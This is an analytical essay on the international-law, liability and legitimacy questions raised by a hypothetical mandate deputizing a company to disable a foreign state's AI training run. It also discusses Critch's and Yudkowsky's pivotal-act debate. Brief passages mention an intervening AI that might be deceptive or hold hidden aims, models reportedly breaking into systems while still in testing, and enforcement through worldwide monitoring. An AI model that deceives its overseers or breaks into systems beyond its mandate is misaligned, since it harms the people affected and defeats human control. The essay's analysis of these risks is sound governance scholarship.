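Suppose the United States obtains a mandate and approves an operation, and Company A then disables the wrong machines, which hold the records of a hospital in State X. The hospital wants compensation, State X's government wants an apology, and its prosecutors want to charge the engineers. International law determines what the United States owes State X. National courts decide what happens to Company A and its staff, and they may punish the engineers even if the United States accepts full responsibility.

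### When a company's act counts as a state's

A state is not ordinarily responsible for what private people do. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the exceptions in its articles on state responsibility (2001). Four of these articles could apply to Company A.

Under Article 5, a state answers for a body that its own law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", as long as the body is acting in that role. The usual example is a private railway with police powers. The state answers when the railway's guards arrest a passenger, even if the government doesn't supervise them, because its law gave them a public power. Only the railway answers if a clerk overcharges for a ticket.

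Article 7 makes the state answer for such a body even when the body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. An arbitral commission applied this rule in the 1920s after two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as officers, whatever their orders were.

Article 8 covers people who have no public power but in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as hackers whom an intelligence agency tells to break into a foreign ministry's computers. Article 11 covers private acts that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Praise is not enough. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini decided to continue it and the authorities complied. If Company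 A attacked the laboratory without permission and the president only praised it, the attack would remain private. If the president claimed it as American policy and ordered the company to keep the machines offline, the United States would probably have adopted it.

Under Article 3, a state cannot excuse a breach of international law by showing that its own law allowed the act. An American statute authorizing Company A would therefore be no defense to State X's claim, and under Article 5 it would help State X attribute the act to the United States.

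### How much control is enough

In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that American authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the main contra force. Nicaragua argued that the contras' killings and kidnappings were therefore American acts, but the judges disagreed. On the evidence before them, even a decisive American part in choosing targets and planning the whole operation was not enough. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

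The Court did treat the mining of Nicaragua's harbors in early 1984 as an American act, because an American agency paid or instructed the people who laid the mines and American agents supervised them. Company A, working from an approved plan under an American official, would resemble the minelayers much more than the contras.

In 1999, at a later stage of the Tadić case, the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test. It held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organized armed group, which means helping to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying for them. But the tribunal was trying an individual and used the test to decide whether a conflict was international. When Bosnia sued Serbia over genocide, the International Court of Justice kept the stricter test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment.

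A government that stays below either threshold is still responsible for its own acts. The United States lost most of the Nicaragua case because arming and training the contras was itself an unlawful use of force, and funding them was unlawful intervention. Schmitt and Watts (2016) apply this to hacking in *Beyond State-Centrism*. They argue that a state that gives a group malware and training to use against another state has intervened unlawfully, even if it is not responsible for what the group then does.

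### The control dilemma

A government cannot get around the limits on its own conduct by deputizing a company, whether it supervises the company closely or lets it decide for itself how to act.

If American officials choose the target, approve the plan and direct the engineers, the operation is American. State X's lawyers then need to ask only whether the United States could lawfully have done the same thing with its own staff. Company A's skill and speed give the United States no additional right, but the company can share in any right the United States has. Schmitt and Watts see no bar to a state authorizing a company to carry out a countermeasure on its behalf.

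If officials loosen their control, Company A loses its claim to public authority. A general permission to hack back, like the one in Representative Graves's 2017 bill, would not restore that claim, because the International Law Commission's commentary excludes laws that permit self-help by citizens from Article 5. A company relying on such a law would be acting privately in State X and could not invoke a state's legal excuse for its conduct. The United States would not be responsible for the hacking itself, but State X could accuse it of knowingly letting its territory be used as a base for attacks.

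A letter of marque would be worse for the government. It would give a particular company a public power and let it choose its own targets, so the United States would be responsible under Articles 5 and 7 for whatever the company did in that role, including acts the government had forbidden.

| Arrangement | Does the United States answer for the company's acts? | What Company A gains |
|---|---|---|
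| General permission to hack back | No, though it may answer for failing to stop them | A defense to American criminal charges |
| License to choose and attack targets | Yes, even if the company disobeys | A public role under American law only |
| Approval and direction of each operation | Yes, including acts incidental to the operation | Better protection at home, and a share in any excuse the United States has |
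| Private attack that Washington later adopts | Yes, as far as it adopts them | Nothing it could have counted on beforehand |

The dilemma is serious only for a government that wants the company's work without taking responsibility for it. A government willing to take responsibility for the operation should choose tight control. So should Company A, because its defenses in American courts depend on having followed orders.

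### Applying this to the August 2026 memorandum

The White House text requires companies to operate "on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government". In *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, a security consultant who spent eleven years dissuading governments from such programs points out that this is nearly the wording of Article 8. The administration uses the language of control to answer the charge of vigilantism, but that language also gives foreign governments grounds to attribute the companies' actions to the United States. The consultant concludes that Washington cannot reassure critics that it controls the companies and also deny responsibility for what they do. This is right for operations that go according to plan, since the government's written approval and direction of each one comes close to a textbook case of effective control.

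Responsibility is harder to assign when an operation goes wrong. Suppose the two directors approve a brief shutdown of the laboratory's machines, and Company A's AI spreads to the hospital's server in the same building. Under the commission's commentary on Article 8, a state's responsibility depends on whether the unauthorized act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Damage to the hospital's server looks incidental, because it is an ordinary risk of the operation the directors approved. If an engineer used the access to copy the laboratory's model for Company A, that would go well beyond the mission and look like private theft.

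Lawyers disagree about the cases in between. Schmitt and Watts think that a state is not responsible if a group under its effective control ignores an order to leave certain targets alone. The commission's commentary says the state is still responsible if it really did have effective control. State X could avoid this dispute by relying on Article 5, under which disobedience doesn't affect responsibility. It would have to show that American law had empowered Company A to exercise public authority, which would be easier if Congress had passed a statute than if the company had only a contract.

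The memorandum has no procedure for compensating foreigners. The consultant notes that all the memorandum's examples of mistakes that require a company to stop involve Americans or computers in the United States. He or she adds that attributing an attack to a state may hurt the victims, because some insurance policies exclude state-backed attacks. If State X's government publicly blamed the United States, the hospital's insurer could have a reason not to pay.

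State X would be entitled to compensation if the operation broke international law, but it might have no way to collect. The United States refused to take part in the later stage of the Nicaragua case, withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and in 1986 vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

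### Responsibility under a UN mandate

An operation that stays within a valid Council resolution does not wrong State X, so responsibility matters mainly when the operation exceeds the resolution or violates other law, such as human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights has twice considered whether the UN or the states that supplied troops were responsible for the troops' conduct.

*Behrami*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2007, concerned the NATO-led force in Kosovo. A group of boys had found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's 1999 campaign. One boy was killed and his brother was blinded. Their father complained against France, whose troops led the force in that area and had not cleared or marked the site. In a joined case, Saramati complained that the force had detained him without trial. The court attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the UN, because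 clearing them was the job of the UN's own mission in Kosovo. It also attributed the detention to the UN, because the Security Council had delegated the power to detain and kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court dismissed both complaints without deciding whether anyone had done wrong.

Britain tried the same defense in *Al-Jedda* (2011), arguing that its detention of Hilal Al-Jedda was the UN's act because the Council had authorized the multinational force in Iraq. British forces in Basra had held Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, for more than three years without charge. The judges found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over those soldiers' actions, and that Britain had violated Al-Jedda's right to liberty. They considered the Kosovo case different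 partly because the coalition was already occupying Iraq under its own command when the Council authorized the force. They also presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly.

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) addresses who is responsible when a state lends its forces to an organization, which the 2001 articles had left open. The answer depends on which of the two had effective control of the conduct. This test is closer to *Al-Jedda* than to *Behrami*, and it puts responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm.

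Under the model clause for State X, an American official directs each operation, so the United States should answer for it. American lawyers could still cite *Behrami*, because the short time limit and the reports that keep the Council in charge are also evidence of its ultimate control. The European judges could not settle the point, since they have no jurisdiction over the United States, but the Council could do so in advance by adding a sentence that makes the United States responsible for its contractors.

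The UN would be responsible for the Inspector's actions. If the Inspector certified a harmless training run as dangerous, the laboratory would probably have no court to hear its complaint. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, but an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016.

### What State X can do to the engineers

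When a state is responsible for an act, the people who carried it out can still be criminally liable. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbor and killed a photographer. France admitted ordering the attack and later paid New Zealand $7 million, but two of the agents had already pleaded guilty to manslaughter in a New Zealand court. In 2009 a court in Italy, a US ally, convicted 23 Americans, nearly all of them CIA employees, of kidnapping an Egyptian cleric in Milan. They were tried in absentia, and the convictions mainly made it risky for them to travel.

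The United States itself treats foreign contractors this way. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, in Milan in July 2025 at American request. Italy extradited him, and he appeared in court in Houston on April 27, 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for the company Shanghai Powerock and hacked American universities to steal COVID-19 research. Prosecutors say that officers of China's Ministry of State Security chose some of the targets, and that on February 22, 2020, an officer told him which researchers' mailboxes to open.

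*Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (Cluley, 2026) reports that Xu has pleaded not guilty and says the police arrested the wrong man. The American position doesn't depend on his guilt. The prosecutors describe detailed direction by a foreign government, which would make the hacking China's act under Article 8, but they still charge the contractor. An FBI official warned that other contractors "face the same risk". State X's prosecutors could quote that warning at the trial of a Company A engineer.

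An American official might answer that Xu allegedly stole medical research, whereas Company A's engineers would be preventing a disaster under a published mandate. A judge might consider this moral difference in sentencing, but it is not a defense under an ordinary hacking statute unless State X's law has a necessity defense that fits. Some lawyers argue that people who act officially for a state have immunity in foreign criminal courts, but states disagree about how far this extends to covert acts on the prosecuting state's territory.

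The engineers would be fairly safe at home, because the United States would be unlikely to extradite people for following its instructions. Abroad, their risk would depend on whether the country they were visiting had an extradition treaty with State X and wanted to honor it. State X could reach Company A more easily if the company had an office, customers or bank accounts there.

### Lawsuits against the company

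NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus to governments. In 2019 WhatsApp sued it in California for using WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it was immune because it had acted for foreign governments. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2021, holding that the American statute on foreign sovereign immunity is the only source of immunity for companies and other entities, and that a private company does not qualify merely because its customers are governments. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

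A judge found NSO liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in December 2024. The following May, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The ban may matter more to a spyware company than the money. NSO was appealing by the end of that year.

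Company A would have a better immunity claim than NSO in one respect, because the United States would have published the company's mandate. NSO did not name its government customers to the court, and no government came forward to support it. But foreign judges need not follow American law on immunity, and if they did, they would find an American precedent against the company.

In American courts, Company A could rely on a 1940 Supreme Court decision, *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* A contractor building dikes for the government on the Missouri River had washed away part of a family's land. The Court held that the contractor was not liable, because Congress had validly authorized the work and the contractor had only carried it out. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Court refused to protect a marketing firm that had sent Navy recruiting messages without the recipients' consent.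 It held that a contractor does not share the government's full immunity and loses protection if it violates both federal law and its instructions.

Company A would therefore be well protected while it followed a valid order, but would have little protection if its AI exceeded that order. Having an order might not be enough, because the laboratory's lawyers would argue that the directors had no authority to give it, given that the memorandum requires the program to respect the international obligations of the United States. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, says it is unclear whether victims could still sue participating companies for hacking. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable against the government, so the company could not use it to make the government pay its legal costs.

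Foreign victims would have a particular reason to sue the company. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for many wrongs, but it excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In 2004, the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to the claim of a Mexican doctor. American drug agents had hired Mexicans to kidnap him and take him to Texas. The exclusion would also apply to a hospital in State X, so the hospital would sue Company A instead.

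The government might then try to end the case by claiming that it would expose state secrets. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit on those grounds against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the August program has a classified annex, so the claim would be plausible. But the government would have to choose to make it, and a dismissal might leave an innocent victim without compensation.

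A statute would be a cleaner way for Congress to protect Company A from lawsuits. After telephone companies helped the government wiretap Americans without warrants, a 2008 statute required courts to dismiss suits against the companies if the attorney general certified that they had acted on certain written assurances. Congress could give Company A similar immunity for operations within written limits, but it should also set up a fund for foreign victims. Otherwise, people in State X would bear the losses from Company A's mistakes.

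### Retaliation

State X might act without waiting for a court. If the United States had broken international law, State X could take countermeasures, and these could affect Company A. For example, it might stop honoring its treaty promises to protect American companies' patents, beginning with Company A's. If Company A had destroyed the laboratory's data center, State X might call that an armed attack and respond with force.

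On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that landed nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps, and the centers there were still not working normally on March 11. Iranian state television said the purpose was to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities.

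Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains why that reason fails. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must establish beforehand that a building is a military objective, and must treat it as civilian if in doubt. A military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and damaging it must bring a definite military advantage. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not meet this test by itself, because the test depends on how the particular building is used. No public evidence shows that any of the warring states' armed forces used these centers.

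A mandate would give State X a much better argument, at least during a war. If Company A ran an attack on State X's military AI from one of its data centers, that building would probably be a lawful target while the operation lasted. Having trained the AI there earlier would not by itself make the building a target. Civilian engineers who took a direct part in the fighting would also lose their protection from attack while they did so.

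Other organizations might have servers in the same building. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes an entire indivisible building a military objective, so an attacker need not count the damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that the attacker must weigh that damage against the military advantage. State X could cite the American view to defend bombing a data center where Company A's customers rented space, perhaps in a third country whose government had never agreed to the operation.

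## What a valid mandate leaves unsettled about legitimacy

In Company A's best case, Congress has passed a clear statute, and the Security Council has adopted the model clause without a veto. The UN's Inspector has certified that the laboratory's training run exceeds the limit, State X has let the 48 hours pass, and an American official has approved a shutdown that damages nothing. Company A's engineers carry it out in a few minutes, exactly as instructed.

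The next morning, people in State X learn that an American company has switched off their country's only serious AI laboratory. They may accept that the operation was lawful and still ask why outsiders should decide what State X can build. Citing the resolution does not answer their question, because they doubt the Council's right to adopt it.

### Legality, acceptance and the right to decide

Part of the trouble is that people use the word *legitimate* to mean several things at once. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* originally used the phrase "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A reader objected that the word blurs different complaints. Someone who says a COVID test isn't legitimate might mean that it doesn't work, that it has side effects, or that regulators haven't approved it. Critch agreed and changed the wording.

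*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Legality is separate from both, and an act can have any one of the three without the others. The commission that called NATO's Kosovo campaign "illegal but legitimate" meant that it was morally justified though unlawful. The operation in State X is lawful but unpopular. Company A might make it popular, for example by having its AI flood State X with persuasive messages about the laboratory, but that would not give the company any right to decide.

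Having the right to decide is also different from being correct. If a bus driver faints, a passenger can take the wheel without anyone's permission. But if half the passengers think the driver is only reaching for a water bottle, it matters a great deal who has the right to take the wheel.

Buchanan and Keohane explain this using *content-independent* reasons, which are reasons to follow a rule whatever one thinks of it. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even one that seems silly. If the Council has the right to decide, State X's officials have a reason not to obstruct the shutdown even if they believe the laboratory is harmless. Otherwise, their reason to stand aside depends on whether the United States is correct about the danger, which they dispute.

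### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Some international lawyers think an institution is legitimate if states created it by consent, under the recognized procedures of international law. On that view, a valid mandate settles the question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane disagree. They argue that many governments violate their own citizens' rights and therefore have no legitimate authority to pass on, and that weak states often have no practical choice but to consent. For example, a country has to join the World Trade Organization to take a full part in the world economy.

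Counting only the consent of democracies helps, but officials still make many decisions that voters never considered, and each step of delegation weakens the voters' influence. Company A's mandate would involve an unusually long chain of delegation. American voters elect a president, the president's ambassador votes in the Council, the Council authorizes the United States, the United States hires Company A, and Company A's engineers start an AI system that works out its own next steps.

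Buchanan and Keohane propose three tests of an institution's legitimacy. *Minimal moral acceptability* requires that it not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of basic human rights such as physical security. *Comparative benefit* requires that it provide something people could not otherwise get, so a feasible alternative that works much better counts against it. *Institutional integrity* requires that its conduct not depart flagrantly from its own procedures and stated goals. Their example of a failure of integrity is Oil-for-Food, the UN's scheme for Iraqi oil sales, whose overseers neglected the UN's own rules on accountability.

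An institution does not have to meet every test perfectly, but the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Because outsiders can rarely check this directly, Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to justify their policies in public, release information, and let critics challenge the terms on which officials are held accountable. They were writing about lasting bodies such as the Security Council, so applying their standard to a single operation goes beyond its original scope. Keohane has also extended it to places with neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public.

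Many people would add the simpler principle that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. The strongest version would give everyone on Earth an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane think this is impossible for now, because the world has no political structure that could support it and no global public used to debating common problems. Equal votes might also be unfair. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that the philosopher Thomas Christiano is committed to calling a law illegitimate if people with unequal stakes had equal votes on it. Lefkowitz sees an advantage in arrangements that let each state decide whether to join.

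If the training run in Company A's case could cause human extinction, everyone has an equal stake in stopping it because their lives depend on it. The stakes are otherwise very unequal, since only State X loses a laboratory. A Chapter VII resolution also takes away the freedom to stay out.

### One government, a coalition and the Council compared

All three kinds of mandate could pass the test of minimal moral acceptability if they authorized only a harmless pause. They would start to fail the test if operations repeatedly shut down hospitals or killed technicians and nobody changed the procedure.

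Whether using Company A is better than the alternatives depends more on the company than on who signs the mandate. If State X's police or American government hackers could stop the run just as well, deputizing Company A would add risk and no benefit. Even if only Company A could stop it, Yudkowsky's point about later developers means that a single shutdown would only be a delay. That delay is worthwhile if governments use it to agree on limits.

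A mandate from the American government alone does worst at giving the people it affects a say. People in State X generally don't vote in American elections, and Buchanan and Keohane consider it a general flaw of democracies that governments answer to their own voters even when their decisions affect foreigners. The mandate would also lack integrity if Congress forbade a training run in State X that it would allow in California.

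A coalition adds the continuing consent of other democracies, which Buchanan and Keohane presume to be necessary. It also does better on integrity if its members obey the limits they enforce. But a large membership doesn't necessarily mean that the members think the coalition has a right to rule. If the coalition controls the supply of advanced chips, a poor country may join because it would otherwise get none.

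The Council gives State X the most say of the three. State X accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN, and Article 31 of the Charter lets a country join a debate, without a vote, if the Council considers its interests specially affected. That is still little say, particularly on AI. A UN advisory body examined prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that seven wealthy countries took part in all of them and more than a hundred countries in none. If State X is one of the countries that took part in none, its first experience of international AI governance could be losing its laboratory. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), an essay by the body's principal researcher, adds that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about being left behind.

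### The Council's unequal membership

The Council's permanent members are five of the powers that won the Second World War. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat, and neither does India, the world's most populous country. On AI, the permanent members' vetoes harm the Council's standing more than the missing seats do, because the vetoes protect the countries where most of the advanced projects are.

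Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if its own procedures predictably defeat the goals it uses to justify itself. They suggest that the Council's legitimacy suffers if its decision-making leaves it unable to stop large-scale human rights violations. The same reasoning would apply if the Council claimed to protect the world from dangerous AI but could act only in countries that have little of it. Their other example, which is closer to State X's case, is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble and in the 1990s relaxed its conditions for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. State X could likewise complain of unequal treatment if the Council stopped its laboratory while a similar one under Chinese or American protection continued to operate.

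The best defense of the Council is that State X would be worse off without it. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states when they act within an institution than when they act outside it. State X would surely prefer an American operation with an Inspector and a time limit to one that Washington launched after giving up on the Council. This is a good reason to go through the Council, but it gives State X no reason to think the Council chooses its targets fairly.

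### A company that gains when its rivals stop

Company A would profit from the shutdown even if its evidence were true and it had no selfish motives. The laboratory's customers might not wait 90 days, and some of its best engineers might look for work elsewhere, perhaps at Company A. State X would have no way to tell whether Company A had planned to benefit.

Chesterman describes a mismatch at the center of AI governance. Users have an interest in restraining technology companies but no leverage over them, while the companies have leverage but no interest in limiting their own behavior if that reduces their profits. A mandate would give Company A more leverage to restrain a competitor without making it restrain itself.

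James Pattison, a British political theorist, reached a stricter conclusion in 2020, arguing that private firms may provide defensive cybersecurity but should not conduct offensive operations, including some of what the industry calls "active defense", such as disrupting a criminal network's computers. One of Pattison's concerns is democratic accountability. Private firms can refuse work, so a democratic decision may come to nothing if no firm will carry it out. For example, the president might approve an operation that only Company A could perform, and the company's board might hold out for better terms. Pattison doubts that any feasible regulation could solve this problem.

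Company A's board would have a commercial reason to welcome some operations and turn down others, even if officials choose the targets and the companies only supply skilled labor, as a defender of the August 2026 program would reply.

### Evidence and tools that only the company has

In spring 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly discover unknown security flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers and use them to break in. Anthropic itself chose to hold back a general release, and gave access to a few providers of critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* welcomes the decision but objects that the public had only the company's goodwill to rely on. It also warns that a government that declines to regulate the strongest laboratories still needs them.

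The US government showed more power over developers in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But officials can order a withdrawal without understanding the model, whereas the Council would have to understand the laboratory's model well enough to judge it. If only Company A could tell which foreign training runs were dangerous, governments would be authorizing action based on a judgment they could not check.

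Buchanan and Keohane compare this kind of situation to buying a used car. If the seller will not let a mechanic examine the car, the buyer can reasonably suspect that something is wrong with it, even without knowing what. Similarly, an institution that keeps withholding the information outsiders need to judge it gives them grounds to presume that it is illegitimate. Company A might have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing its evidence could teach others how to build the dangerous system, but outsiders would still have grounds for that presumption.

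Independent experts are also scarce. According to Chesterman, a Stanford index tracked dozens of significant AI models in 2022, and all but three came from industry. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go to companies, compared with about 20 percent two decades ago. An Inspector looking for people who understand the largest training runs would find that many of them work for Company A or its competitors.

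If Company A used a very capable AI system to enter the laboratory's computers, officials would have to trust that system as well as the company. Critch warns that an AI carrying out such an intervention could be deceptive, or could have aims that conflict with humanity's in ways nobody understands. The United States would then be taking the kind of risk it had accused the laboratory of taking.

### Effects that outlast the mandate

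The model clause expires after 90 days, but several of its effects would last longer. The laboratory might never regain its place in the market. Company A would keep its intrusion tools and its experience of using them. Other governments could cite the operation to justify sending their own companies into foreign computers.

The East India Company is the best-known example of a state giving public powers to a business and later having trouble with the result. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 to trade. In the early nineteenth century it controlled half of global trade and had its own army, and Chesterman thinks the power of today's technology giants rivals the company's. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the published version of the essay, recounts how Britain responded to the Indian Rebellion of 1857 by transferring the company's territories, armies and administration to the Crown.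 Chesterman can imagine states similarly taking over the most powerful AI companies, but sees no appetite for it now. The comparison with Company A is loose, because the model clause would give it one narrow task and no territory. But Britain did not intend in 1600 to create a company that would rule much of India, and it took over that rule only after the rebellion.

A mandate for a full pivotal act would have to last a long time. Some readers of Critch's essay pointed out that burning the world's AI chips would achieve little by itself, because governments would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To preserve the result, the company would have to keep monitoring everyone and stopping them from rebuilding, which amounts to governing them.

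Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Critch's own alternative. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes an "AI immune system", a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Many states and companies would each build part of it, so that nobody imposed the whole network on the world. Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused to take part. These questions apply to any lasting ban on dangerous AI, including one that the Council enforced. A 90-day mandate avoids them because it does not try to keep the world safe after it expires.

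### Harm that begins before the mandate

Company A would have to develop the means of disabling foreign laboratories before anyone could authorize it to use them. Critch argues that planning a pivotal act does harm even if the act never happens. A company with such a plan would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and outsiders would no longer want to work with it. As the company grew, staff would suspect colleagues who questioned the plan. Once the company had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defense. Competitors would probably learn of the plan from departing employees. They would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take greater risks to get ahead.

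Critch presents these as predictions and does not test them against the history of real organizations, but they are plausible. A public mandate would ease some of the fear, because other developers would know what Company A was allowed to do and who had to approve it. It would not help during the years of preparation before the mandate. Governments could avoid much of the problem by developing the tools themselves, which Critch's position allows.

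Most of the critical replies attacked Critch's alternative of winning outsiders' help with regulation. Skeptics argued that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a virus more dangerous to study it, although everyone knows what a plague is and the commercial rewards are much smaller than in AI. One thought a company acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a group of governments, even after allowing for hostile reactions. Another reader commented on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Critch answered that such critics were weighing the act and ignoring the effects of the intention beforehand.

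The evidence since 2022 does not settle this. Outsiders are easier to alarm than they were, and in September 2026 the Security Council heard two AI chief executives describe the risks. But the Council adopted nothing, as the skeptics would have predicted.

One reader suggested, and Critch liked, the compromise view that any realistic plan needs both technical and political ability, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other. A company that could do everything alone would not need a mandate in practice, and a government would not need the company if it could persuade every country to stop. Company A is between these two cases, so a mandate would be useful to it.

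### The case for accepting an imperfect mandate

No real institution satisfies every test, and people have good reason to cooperate with many that fall short. Buchanan and Keohane warn that refusing support to every unjust institution would be self-defeating, because progress toward justice requires institutions that work. They would accept an institution that fails one or two of their tests if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it would be bad enough, and it has the resources and the will to correct the fault.

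Someone who believes the training run could kill everyone will think this exception obviously applies, while State X's officials, who do not believe it, will think it obviously does not. The exception is therefore safe to use only if the evidence of danger can persuade people who are not already convinced, because otherwise any company that was frightened enough, or said it was, could claim it.

Waiting can also do harm. One reply to Critch compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. The writer would release it without hesitation, because official approval would take at least a decade and a great many people would die in the meantime. The comparison assumes that the virus works and does no harm, which an outsider would most want to check, but it is a fair criticism of people who treat delay as the safe choice. In Company A's case,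 the harm from waiting is a strong argument for a quick suspension that officials can reverse if they are wrong. It is a much weaker argument for destroying the machines, since a suspension would also stop the run and leave time to examine the evidence.

States also have their own interests. The American government wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and State X's ministers may have staked their careers on the laboratory. Chesterman, whose main worry is corporate power, acknowledges that some authoritarian governments use AI or co-opt technology companies to strengthen their own power. Replacing Company A with a government agency would therefore not make the operation disinterested.

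Governments are usually easier to hold accountable than companies, but it matters who can hold them accountable. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, which does little for the people who live under its rules. Similarly, American officials' accountability to American voters would do little for people in State X.

The last argument for granting a mandate is that a company refused one might sabotage the laboratory in secret if it sincerely expected human extinction. It would then have no Inspector, no time limit and nobody to report to, and State X would be worse off than under the mandate. But governments should be wary if the company itself makes this argument, because it would then be a threat, and granting the mandate would encourage other companies to make threats too.

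These arguments support an imperfect mandate for an inspection or a short suspension, but not one that lets the company choose its targets, because none of them gives a reason to trust the company's choices.

### What better design could change

The most valuable improvement would be an independent finding of danger. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that international institutions adapt "notice and comment", a procedure in which officials publish a proposed rule and invite objections before adopting it. The Council could publish its criteria for a dangerous training run and hear objections from governments, laboratories and scientists before anyone accused a particular laboratory. Experts from several countries, including one whom State X chose, could then apply the criteria and write a report. Company A could submit evidence but not help write the report. The shortage of independent experts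 would limit this, though the UN could pay well for a permanent staff and bar them from working for AI companies for some years after they leave.

The conflict of interest would be smaller if government staff carried out the shutdown. Company A would not see its rival's secrets, and Pattison's objection to private offensive operations would no longer apply. The company would still benefit while the laboratory was idle, so the US government could order it to suspend its own comparable training for that period. Company A would keep any lead it already had, but it would not get further ahead as a direct result of the operation. Its willingness to accept this condition would also be some evidence that it believed its own warnings.

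Stronger regulation in the United States would help with integrity, because Washington would be asking State X to accept rules that American companies also had to follow. Just Security's article proposes that governments license training runs above a set size and have the power to stop the release of dangerous models. The power to stop releases would not be enough on its own, because it would apply only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while the company was still testing them.

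Reviewers, with no American vote among them, could examine the operation afterwards, judge whether the evidence had justified the shutdown at the time, and award compensation. They could also publish their findings so that journalists and scientists could challenge them. But they could rarely learn whether the shutdown had prevented a disaster, because the model would never have existed. Buchanan and Keohane's standard relies heavily on institutions correcting themselves as outsiders discover their mistakes. Without that correction, a Council that stopped harmless training runs might go on believing that it had prevented disasters.

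A better-designed mandate could not remove the vetoes, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter. It also could not restore the months of work the laboratory lost, and the people who learned how to break into a data center would keep that knowledge.

A valid mandate also could not settle how much danger people should accept in return for what AI might bring them. Someone in State X whose child has an untreatable disease might accept more risk for faster medical research than someone in a healthier country would. An inspector's measurement of the size of a training run would not show whose preference should prevail. Any limit the Council wrote into the annex would still decide between them, and State X would have had no vote on it.
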